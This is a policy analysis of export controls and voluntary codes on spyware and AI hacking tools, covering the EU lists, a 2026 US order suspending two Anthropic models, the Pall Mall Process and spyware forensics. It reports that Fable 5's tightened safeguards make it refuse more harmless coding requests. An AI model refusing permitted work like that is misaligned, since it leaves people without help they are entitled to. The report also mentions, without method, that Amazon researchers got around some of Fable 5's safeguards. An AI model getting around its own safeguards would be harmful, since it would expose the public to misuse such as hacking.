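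Bulgarian officials, for example, approved sales to governments with poor human rights records. Human Rights Watch (2026) obtained licensing documents for Circles, a surveillance company in the same corporate group as NSO. Between 2018 and 2023, Bulgaria licensed Circles' exports to 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The products mostly intercept calls and locate phones through the telephone network, so they come under different entries on the list from the one covering the console that controls spyware.

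The documents show that officials approved sales to states known to have used similar tools against journalists and activists. They do not link a licensed product to a particular victim or prove that Circles delivered anything, and Human Rights Watch doesn't know whether it did. Bulgaria's economy minister replied that the ministry had a policy of "zero tolerance for abuses". The Commission said that member states were "solely responsible" for licensing decisions.

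Data that the group published in May, summarised in a separate Human Rights Watch (2026) statement, also includes Polish exports of interception systems to Rwanda in 2023. These countries may stand out partly because they answered Human Rights Watch's request for records, which went to all 27 member states. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that France, Greece, Spain, Germany and Italy, all known exporters of surveillance technology, refused or ignored the request. The public therefore cannot tell whether their licensing is better or worse than Bulgaria's.

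### When Wassenaar cannot agree

Some changes to the common list have gone through despite Russia's obstruction since 2022. The EU's 2024 update incorporated decisions that Wassenaar and three similar groups formally took in 2023. But additions covering important new technologies stalled, and the European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour.

Governments first responded with lists of their own. The law firm Hogan Lovells names seven EU states with national controls on emerging technologies, including France, Germany and Italy, and notes that the lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. An exporter refused a licence in one country might therefore not need one for the same product in a neighbouring country. The EU regulation partly addresses this. According to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026), the Commission publishes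 the national lists together, and one member state can require a licence for an item that only another has listed.

The United States did something similar in September 2024, when the Commerce Department imposed controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and some other items without waiting for Wassenaar members to agree on them. It also created an exception for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls, which gave allies a commercial reason to copy the American list.

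In September 2025, the Commission added blocked items to the EU's common list even though Wassenaar had not adopted them. The regulation lets the Commission amend that list in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of groups such as Wassenaar, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. This seems to require Wassenaar to decide first, but the Commission proposed a more flexible route in January 2024. On 23 May 2025, the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". They had made these commitments without Russia's consent, and the Commission used them to list the items.

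This replaced a process that any of 42 states could veto with an agreement among 27, and it relies on a generous reading of "commitments". A company that loses a sale might challenge that reading in court. The Commission's power to amend the list is also limited to five years from September 2021. A second *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), published in July, records six updates to the list by December 2025 and argues for extending the power by another five years.

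The latest update followed on 14 September 2026 and took effect on 20 November. *Check your material master*, a summary by the trade-software company AEB, lists equipment for making advanced chips, more types of integrated circuit, high-temperature materials and gas-turbine compressor technology. It also mentions some libraries under information security.

Coordinated lists work best when the states that adopt them make most of what they want to control. This is roughly the case for the most advanced chipmaking equipment, which comes from a few allied countries, but much less so for hacking tools, because an EU list does not bind vendors in Israel or India and a small team can write an exploit almost anywhere.

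Without consensus, members also find it hard to correct or remove old entries. They still disagree about whether the 2013 text covers a finished exploit, and they would need Russia's agreement to settle the question by amending the list. The United States was fortunate to seek its exemptions for defensive research in 2016 and 2017, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

There is no public record of a Wassenaar proposal to control AI models or AI hacking tools. Members negotiate in private, so one may exist, but adopting it would require the consent of both the United States and Russia. AEB's summary of the 2026 EU update doesn't mention AI models either. If the EU's 27 member states wanted to control them, they could try adding a common list entry, as they did for chips. The chip entry took effect in every member state on the same day and left each government to decide its own companies'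 license applications.

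## Applying export law to AI models: the US order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's AI models. It acted by letter, without adding an entry to any control list. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the same evening, and the department withdrew the order 18 days later.

### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the defensive programme that had started with Mythos Preview.

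Anthropic and the administration already distrusted each other. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. Officials also worried about who was getting access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, in *The week that changed AI* (2026), cite a Washington Post report that the government approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

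On 11 June Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told senior officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to a source at Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The source said the government gave no details of the threat. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning asking Anthropic to withdraw the model.

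The formal order reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the order, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

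Lutnick partly relaxed the order in a second letter, dated 26 June and quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could now supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of approved American institutions at more than 100. A third letter withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June.

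| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US institutions |
| From 1 July | The general public worldwide | Approved US institutions, with foreign partners still waiting |

After the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government over foreign partners' access to Mythos 5. Officials therefore kept a say in who got the model, even without a licence requirement.

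### The legal basis

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for particular exports. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS, the department's export-control bureau, had sent Nvidia such letters about chip sales to China. These letters take effect immediately and require no public consultation.

The letter cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to military intelligence services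 in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The regulation fits the order badly, because the regulation concerns particular countries and the order covered every foreigner. Commerce could argue that only a broad rule would work for an online service, because a Chinese officer can sign up through a company in Canada. But Lutnick didn't make that argument in the letter.

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters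 did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications, so an application to supply one foreign customer would have gone through more departments than the order barring supply to all of them.

### What counts as an export when the product is a remote service

Users of Fable 5 receive only its answers, while the model stays on servers Anthropic controls. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), law professor Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be treating as the export: the model's weights, its outputs, and access to it.

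The weights are the easiest to fit into export law because they are the technology itself. Ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

Outputs do travel to the user. American rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer explaining how to build an attack tool might qualify, much as it might under Wassenaar's technology entry, but an answer about a tax form would not. The essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, published by the Harvard Law Review, points out that Lutnick's letter named the two models, not any category of output, and did not identify a controlled item that the outputs would help develop.

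On the remaining issue, access, the government's own earlier guidance weakened its case. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked the power. China's draft catalogue, published four months after the order, exempts access through an API.

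The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If users can copy a model's abilities that way, access may amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. American law does not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is good, but distillation can copy much of what makes a model valuable without recovering the original weights.

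The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exemption for widely disseminated software. This is in tension with the argument about access, because if users never receive the model, Anthropic has neither exported it to them nor disseminated it.

Lawyers disagreed about how weak the order's legal basis was. Rozenshtein thought the framework was at least plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which removed much of the reason for a court to decide whether the order was lawful.

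### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

The order still allowed American citizens and permanent residents inside the country to use both models. Anthropic could not separate them from other users because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order would also have covered a French engineer working in Boston. Deemed exports had troubled university labs in 2015, but professors know which students have access to their labs.

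Many people also reach a model through another company's product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses that internal tools, coding software and automated agents might be passing foreign employees' requests to a controlled model. In such cases Anthropic may know the paying company but not the individual user.

Commerce could have issued a narrower order barring only users in the countries named in the regulation it cited, though Axios reports that Anthropic was already keeping its top models from foreign adversaries. The order therefore mainly added restrictions on allies and on foreigners living in the United States.

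### The stated danger and the terms of the settlement

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not give the evidence. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, defended the order more fully in public, saying that a trusted partner of both sides had found a serious problem, that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted reluctantly. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute.

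Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. In its later tests, several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, reproduced the results in Amazon's report. If that is right, the order denied foreigners help they could get elsewhere. But the company was testing its own product, and officials' concerns went beyond this one report. Anthropic has acknowledged that no developer can make safeguards perfect and that someone will probably find a much broader way around them. If that happens, the public would have a model with the abilities of Mythos 5.

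Security specialists mostly took Anthropic's side. Nearly 150 of them signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the 30 June letter records Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic promised government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research. The company also tightened Fable 5's safeguards, so the model now refuses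 more harmless coding requests. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### The order as a procedure

The order's main strength was speed. The shutdown came less than five hours after the letter, whereas the United States took almost eight years to adopt the 2013 intrusion-software entries. Commerce was also quick to correct the order, and its spokesman cited the two weeks of work before the first relaxation as evidence of diligence.

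The order saved time partly by skipping steps that would have tested the evidence. Kessler told Congress that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon. Asked who does such evaluations, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The department has not publicly explained how its testers' reported view fits with the emergency.

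The order was too broad and too narrow. It covered every foreigner but only two models, regardless of what other models could do. It also had no exemption for cyber defence, so Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 along with everybody else. The 2021 rule on intrusion software, by contrast, lets an American firm send a listed testing tool to many foreign companies without applying for a licence.

The government published no criterion for deciding that these models needed a licence. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pass the bar set by Mythos, but nobody said what the bar was or how to measure it. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that asked developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. It also called for a process that would use classified benchmarks to decide which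 models the order would cover. After June, developers had reason to doubt that the arrangement was voluntary. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal".

Anthropic could apply for a licence or go to court, but the letters offered no hearing or appeal and set no test for lifting the controls. It got its models back by sending senior technical staff to Washington that weekend and negotiating almost daily. A small developer would find that harder, and customers had no part in the talks.

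The order hit US allies hardest. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release, yet the order made no exception for foreign government testers. Politicians across Europe responded by calling for AI that Washington could not switch off, according to Shamir's *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). If their governments act on these calls, future American orders will have less effect.

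### From one government to many

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The June order suggests that the servers are the chokepoint for a remote service, since one letter to one company took the models away from users around the world. A country could therefore enforce an international limit very quickly on models that developers host themselves. The same letter would have been useless against GLM-5.3, because Z.ai is outside American jurisdiction and anyone can already copy the weights.

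The episode does little to show whether several governments could agree on such an order. They would want to see the evidence, which Commerce had not given in writing even to Anthropic. They would also want to know that Washington was treating OpenAI the same way, but they could not check this because the letters were private and the full terms of the commitments are secret. The controls were also too brief to show whether attackers would have switched to other models.

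An agreement among many states would also need a different target. The June order restricted foreigners, but Americans could still legally use the same models and Anthropic could still build stronger ones. Chatham House cites reports that the company's engineers were helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. If every government followed this example, each would keep its best hacking models for itself.

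## Winning state support: the Pall Mall Process

Governments are reluctant to give up their commercial hacking tools, though they would like other states and criminals to have fewer of them. Britain and France built the Pall Mall Process around that preference. They ask governments to regulate the tools and use them responsibly, without asking any government to stop buying them.

### The Declaration of February 2024

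Participants issued the first text at Lancaster House in London on 6 February 2024. The British government's published version, *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), lists 26 states as represented, along with the African Union, the Gulf Cooperation Council, 14 industry participants and 12 research groups, charities and individual experts. Google, Meta and Microsoft took part, but Martin notes that the companies whose products had been linked to abuses did not.

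The "we" in the Declaration includes states, companies and academics, and the verbs are weak. Participants "resolve" to start a process and to explore what legitimate and responsible use might mean. They "encourage" companies to respect human rights. They "reaffirm" that states should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools, a principle UN members had already accepted. A Lawfare commentator complained that the text made "absolutely no commitment to actually do anything", but was hopeful because some of the governments seemed dedicated to the problem.

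The Declaration established the premise that many of these tools have legitimate uses. It also introduced the four "pillars" that the next text uses as headings.

### The Code of Practice of April 2025

The Code of Practice applies only to states. Britain and France prepared it with a consultation in autumn 2024, which drew 73 respondents from the public sector, industry and civil society, according to RUSI's *Paris, Pall Mall and a Code of Practice for Cyber Capabilities*. Participants then sent in tracked changes to a shared draft, and each state decided at the end whether to endorse the final text, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Spyware reform led by France and UK advances* describes. A reluctant government could stay out, but it did not have the veto that Wassenaar's consensus rule would have given it.

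Under each pillar of the Pall Mall Process's Code, supporting states say they "will commit to" a set of aims. The Code then lists practices that would serve those aims.

| Pillar | Aim | One of the practices |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Act lawfully and respond to irresponsible activity | Consider the risk of internal repression and serious human rights abuses when licensing exports |
| Precision | Avoid irresponsible use or reduce its consequences | Use the tools only where necessary for lawful purposes, such as investigating serious crime |
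| Oversight | Check that the government's own activity is legal and responsible | Follow and record a clear process for authorising use |
| Transparency | Help governments and companies understand their suppliers and tools | Define a process for deciding what to do about newly discovered software flaws |

Suppose a police force wants to send a suspect the malicious picture message described earlier. The vendor's government should already have considered whether the force might use the spyware for repression. The force should be investigating a serious crime and have recorded who approved the operation. If the force's own government knows about the flaw the message exploits, it should have a procedure for deciding whether to tell the app's maker.

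The Code doesn't say what that procedure should favour. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins* points out that governments don't have to notify the maker when they buy or exploit a zero-day. The Code also doesn't prohibit them from buying high-risk spyware.

Of the 47 practices in the Code, 17 begin with "exploring" opportunities to do something, so a state can satisfy them by discussing an idea without acting on it. These 17 practices cover excluding irresponsible vendors from government contracts, reporting on oversight, giving people a way to raise concerns about misuse, and making export licensing more transparent. The Code uses the firmer verb "ensuring" for the government's internal authorisation process and its own respect for human rights. The wording therefore tends to be weakest where outsiders could check on a government or where a vendor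 could lose business. The exception is independent review, which states commit to setting up or maintaining through a court, a legislature or another independent authority.

The passage on accountability is weaker in the Code than in the Declaration. The Declaration called for action, "as appropriate", to "hold States accountable" when their conduct was inconsistent with human rights law. The corresponding sentence in the Code calls for action to "promote international adherence to this Code of Practice" and to address irresponsible activity, but does not mention holding states accountable.

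### The Industry Guidelines of November 2026

In November 2025, Britain and France began consulting on guidelines for companies. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports 68 responses, 27 of them from private industry. According to the organisers' summary, companies differed widely in how well they vetted customers, checked their supply chains and disclosed their owners.

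The guidelines call on companies to do these things more consistently, and Starks lists their main headings as compliance, due diligence, risk management and monitoring. A vendor should obey export controls, assess the risks of a sale, build in technical safeguards and keep track of who can use its product. It should halt sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. Companies need only "consider" offering remedies to people their tools have already harmed. The digital-rights group Access Now had argued for mandatory kill switches, which could disable a product after its sale.

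Fourteen governments endorsed the guidelines on 11 November, including Britain, France, the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan. Companies did not endorse them, so a vendor that ignores the guidelines is not breaking a commitment it made.

### Counting the supporters

Press totals for the Code differ mainly because states joined at different times. CyberScoop's *Voluntary 'Pall Mall Process' seeks to curb spyware abuses* gives 21, the number that signed in Paris in early April 2025. According to the Pall Mall Process's official update log, Romania and the United States joined next, followed by Finland, South Korea, Latvia and, in October 2025, Belgium, which brought the total to 27. A British government notice a month later, *UK and France seek views on commercial cyber intrusion industry practices* (2025), refers to "over 27 countries", but the official list had exactly 27.

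Martin writes that the "remaining 15" supporters of the Code did not endorse the guidelines. The Code had 27 supporters and 14 governments endorsed the guidelines, which would leave 13. The remainder would be 15 only if two of those 14 governments had never supported the Code.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in April 2026 that around 100 countries had bought commercial intrusion software, up from 80 in 2023, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns "Cybersecurity Naivety" Must End* (2026).

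| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 26 | States represented in London in February 2024 |
| 27 | States supporting the Code of Practice |
| 43 | Countries represented at the third conference, in November 2026 |
| 14 | Governments endorsing the Industry Guidelines |
| About 100 | Countries that have bought commercial intrusion tools |

Many of the Code's 27 supporters may never have bought the tools, so they can't all be counted among the about 100 buyers in the British intelligence estimate. Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* found that fewer than half of the signatories use commercial surveillance tools. If that holds for all 27, the Code covers at most 13 of the buyers.

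Messieh reports that 14 of the EU's 27 members have bought spyware from NSO Group. Only eight EU members are outside the Code, so at least six of its supporters must have been NSO customers. On these figures, between 6 and 13 of about 100 buyers have accepted the Code. The range is rough because governments hide their purchases and a past customer may no longer use the product.

Attendance is an even poorer guide to commitment. Eight of the 26 states represented in London do not appear among the Code's supporters: Australia, Canada, Cyprus, Czechia, Malaysia, New Zealand, Norway and Singapore. The supporters also include nine states that were not on the London list, among them Ghana, Hungary and the Netherlands.

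### Who is missing

Recorded Future notes that most offensive cyber firms operate in Israel, India and Italy, and that only Italy has signed the Code. Israel and India do not take part in the Pall Mall Process. China and Russia have not signed the Code either.

The Code's supporters are mostly European. Nineteen belong to the EU, and only Ghana, Japan, South Korea and the United States are outside Europe. The supporters do not include Bulgaria, which licensed surveillance exports by NSO's sister company Circles, or Spain, whose absence Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs described to Panagiotopoulos as "striking".

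The Code also lacks the support of Oman, Turkmenistan, Ethiopia, Turkey, Egypt, Azerbaijan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which appeared in the earlier cases as buyers of surveillance products or as prospective or licensed destinations for them. The Gulf Cooperation Council had a representative in London in 2024, but no Gulf state has signed.

Few governments have explained their absence, so the reasons are partly guesswork. If they joined, Israel and India would accept scrutiny of industries that their own agencies may rely on. Paulus thinks many buyers, particularly those with poorly funded armed forces and intelligence agencies, won't accept any mechanism that holds them to account because the tools matter too much to their national security. Another analysis in Lawfare identifies a conflict of interest that also affects supporters, because governments decide who may export spyware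 and are themselves customers of the industry.

Britain and France also chose to start with a small group of like-minded governments and a narrow problem because, according to Paulus, earlier diplomatic efforts on cyber security had gathered many states and achieved little. They still wanted countries that mattered to the market, including Luxembourg and Ireland, where some vendors have part of their corporate structure, and Poland, Hungary and Greece, where serious abuses had taken place. They have since held events in the Western Balkans, Southeast Asia and Latin America to recruit more states, and planned a workshop for Africa in autumn 2026.

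### The United States from 2024 to 2026

The United States was represented in London in 2024, under President Joe Biden. Donald Trump had returned to office by the Paris conference in April 2025, and the United States was not among the Code's 21 initial signatories.

During a workshop on building safeguards into hacking tools, JD Work of the National Security Council, a member of the US delegation, said that technical solutions were impossible and that the best way to improve the market was for bad actors to know "we'll kill them". The Record reports that people who heard the remark were unsure whether it reflected a change in American policy.

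The United States joined soon afterwards and was on the official list by 25 April. In November 2026 it endorsed the Industry Guidelines. The State Department did not respond to Starks's request for comment, so it is hard to know how much the endorsement will affect American purchases or export licences. But American support for the process has at least continued through a change of administration.

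### The case for a voluntary text

Voluntary texts take little time to agree on. The Code took 14 months from the London conference, and the guidelines took another 19. By contrast, the UN's new permanent forum on cyber security works by consensus. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies that includes Microsoft and Cisco, expects this to make meaningful policies extremely difficult to adopt (*International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026*, 2026).

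A text without penalties can also attract governments accused of abusing spyware. Greece and Poland joined in 2024 despite accusations that they had used it improperly for political advantage, and Italy signed the Code soon after reports that its intelligence services had targeted migrants' rights activists. Signing at least makes a government easier to embarrass. Freedom House's *How the Pall Mall Process Can Help Combat Commercial Spyware Abuse* describes the initiative as promising and calls for civil society to hold such governments to their commitments.

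The process also brings buyers, sellers and critics together. Paulus says that drafting the Code started new discussions inside governments, which is plausible because police, spies, diplomats and licensing officials often work separately. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now, which had wanted stronger texts, told CyberScoop in 2025 that the process was "really the only sort of multilateral effort that we have".

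Finally, governments can join without giving up uses they consider legitimate. When the French foreign ministry presented the Industry Guidelines, it said that they do not call into question the use of such tools for national security, defence, the fight against organised crime or cyber security. It also said that a voluntary code is not "an optional code", because governments have given their word before their peers and citizens.

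### The case against it

Governments can break that promise without anyone noticing. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, told Starks that countries are taking national measures but have no clear way to track them and no real reporting mechanism. Paulus warns that the Code becomes "a mere declaration of intent" without a way to hold states to account.

Like the guidelines, the Code has no penalties. Uren (2026), in *Punish the Wicked, Reward the Righteous*, calls such voluntary standards relatively useless without strong government action. Supporters could answer that the texts encourage governments to use strong powers they already have, such as licensing and procurement. But the Code only asks them to explore ways of excluding bad vendors from public contracts. Amirfar (2026), in *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, wants states to work towards a binding, enforceable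 framework instead.

Britain and France have commercial interests of their own. According to Martin, some participants complained in 2025 that the two governments were trying to limit other states' access to the tools while promoting their own spyware industries. This gives a government that depends on imports a reason to distrust the rules, even if the rules are sound.

Critics also worry that vendors can use the process to repair their reputations. In January 2026 NSO Group published a transparency report that advertised its contribution to the framework. TechNadu's *Spyware Vendor's Pall Mall Claims Trigger Civil Society Backlash* reports that critics accused NSO of whitewashing. The British consultation notice had said that answering the questionnaire did not make a company a member of the initiative. Diplomats told Panagiotopoulos that they would not consult companies under sanctions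 or facing legal proceedings in participating states.

According to The Record, many participants wanted vendors with a record of abuse to take part in the Pall Mall Process, in the hope of real reform. Experts feared that a clear line between responsible and irresponsible firms would drive the worst ones underground. Civil society leaders were willing to admit NSO only if it was ready to commit to major reforms.

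### Has the Code changed anything?

The Economic Security Council of Ukraine has made the most direct attempt to assess whether countries supporting the Code have changed how they handle intrusion tools. It presented its study to Ukraine's parliament about a year after the Paris conference. According to the Tech Accord, the study found little evidence of change in any of these countries. Spyware companies were still present or had technical infrastructure in seven of them: the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Hungary, Greece and Ireland.

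Mia Vybranovska's study analysed companies that develop, license or support technology for remote device access, data extraction and covert surveillance, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Israel, India, and Russia*. It concluded that 21 of the 31 largest makers operated outside international regulatory frameworks, and named Israel, India and Russia as important home states. All three states are supposed to apply the Wassenaar list, so the study evidently does not treat a company as inside a framework just because its home state applies the list.

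dev.ua's *Two-thirds of the largest producers of cyber-espionage tools are outside international control* also gives the study's market figures: more than $55 billion in 2025 and perhaps $168.7 billion by 2033, or growth of about 15 per cent a year. A forecast like this cannot show whether the Code works, because the market might have grown faster without it.

The number of companies is also a weak measure of what governments do. The Code contains no commitment to expel spyware companies, and a government could tighten its authorisation rules or refuse a contract without any vendor moving. A better test would compare export refusals, published policies on the use of hacking tools and decisions to exclude vendors from public contracts before and after April 2025. Much of that information is secret, and supporting states have no duty to report it. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt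 the Code's influence, but it was done too early and measures too little to show that the Code has failed.

Diplomats answer the broader criticism by pointing to work under way. Britain and France hold quarterly workshops to help supporting governments put the Code into practice, and they told Panagiotopoulos they intend to monitor progress and measure its effects. Implementation is also next on the agenda after the November conference. Despite the study's findings, Pavlo Frolov, a member of Ukraine's parliament who was involved in presenting it, said he and his colleagues had started an effort to have Ukraine join the process.

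### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

On 9 November 2026, two days before the Industry Guidelines, governments and AI companies signed another voluntary text in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

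Only five of the nine states support the Pall Mall Code. The United States endorsed the spyware guidelines that week but did not sign the Paris Call, although two of its leading AI developers did. China, Google, Meta and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, also did not sign it.

The signatories commit to building a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, especially loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. If they do, outsiders will have results to compare, which the Pall Mall texts do not provide.

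Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to have a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

That last promise goes further than anything in the Industry Guidelines, which left out the kill switches that civil society had asked for. But the Paris Call does not specify how capable or dangerous a model must be before its developer has to shut it down. Developers also cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. For those copies, they only "acknowledge" the risk that someone will remove a model's safeguards, and they stress the benefits of publishing weights.

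On incident reporting, the signatories commit to sharing information but agree only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. The text sets no deadline for any of this and contains no commitment about governments' own use of AI models for hacking.

### What wider support cost

The Pall Mall texts cover tools sold on the market and exclude those that governments develop themselves. This made them easier for Britain, France and the United States to accept, since all three can build some of the tools they need. The limits are therefore more restrictive for countries that have to buy all their tools, which may be one reason so few of those countries have joined.

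Accepting legitimate use from the beginning had a similar effect. It reassured police and intelligence agencies, but Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, told Panagiotopoulos that the process had moved states "from a denialism of use to an embrace of use". She had been more positive when the Code appeared, describing it in Just Security's *One Step Forward?* as concrete action towards regulation and accountability. Both judgements are reasonable, because a government that admits to using spyware is easier to question about it but can also cite the Code as evidence that such use is normal.

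The drafters also defined "responsible" use fairly loosely. The Code refers to domestic law, international law, human rights and the UN's norms for state behaviour, but Paulus notes that states disagree about what each requires in practice. Ní Aoláin adds that the Code does not settle what happens when domestic law conflicts with international standards. A government whose law allows it to spy on journalists could therefore sign without first changing that law.

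Letting states endorse each text separately kept the process moving, because 14 governments could adopt the guidelines without waiting for the others. It also let at least 13 supporters of the Code avoid endorsing standards for companies they might buy from or license. Weak wording alone was evidently not enough to keep those governments' support, and it has not persuaded Israel or India to join.

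## Checking compliance: forensic investigation of spyware

Neither the Wassenaar Arrangement nor the Pall Mall Process has inspectors, and Pall Mall does not require governments to disclose their own lapses. Most public knowledge of spyware abuse comes from people who examine victims' devices. The best-known groups doing this work are the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and Amnesty International's Security Lab. They work with local campaign groups, journalists and the technology companies whose products the spyware attacks.

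### From a warning to a named vendor

Suppose the malicious picture message from the earlier example infects a journalist's phone. The journalist notices nothing because the attack is "zero-click", meaning it works without the owner tapping anything. An investigation often begins when a technology company detects such attacks on its own service and warns the likely targets. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) treats Apple's warnings as "high-confidence indicators" that someone has targeted the recipient with commercial spyware. A warning does not establish that the attack succeeded, or whose spyware it was. Investigators have much less evidence to work with when a journalist has only a hunch, perhaps because a private message has leaked.

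The investigators then examine the phone or a copy of its logs and backups. They look for programs that don't belong there, unexplained crashes and connections to unfamiliar servers. A clear trace is strong evidence of infection, but finding nothing proves little because phones discard old logs and spyware can delete its own files.

To identify the product, investigators compare the traces with those from earlier cases. A trace might be the name of a hidden program, a server's address or a passage of code. One shared name could be a coincidence, so the match is much more convincing when several unrelated traces agree, or when investigators recover the spyware itself.

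Researchers can also find evidence of spyware by looking for the servers that control it. These servers may respond to connections in an unusual way, so researchers search the internet for others that respond the same way and group them into clusters that seem to share an operator. Recorded Future's *Tracking Candiru’s DevilsTongue Spyware in Multiple Countries* describes eight clusters connected with the spyware of Candiru, an Israeli-founded vendor. Five were probably still active, including ones linked to Hungary and Saudi Arabia. The status of two others, associated with Azerbaijan, was uncertain because the researchers had found no servers there that dealt directly with victims' devices. Mapping servers can therefore show that a government probably has a working spyware system, but not whom it is watching. Hungary supports the Pall Mall Code, but the Code does not forbid owning spyware.

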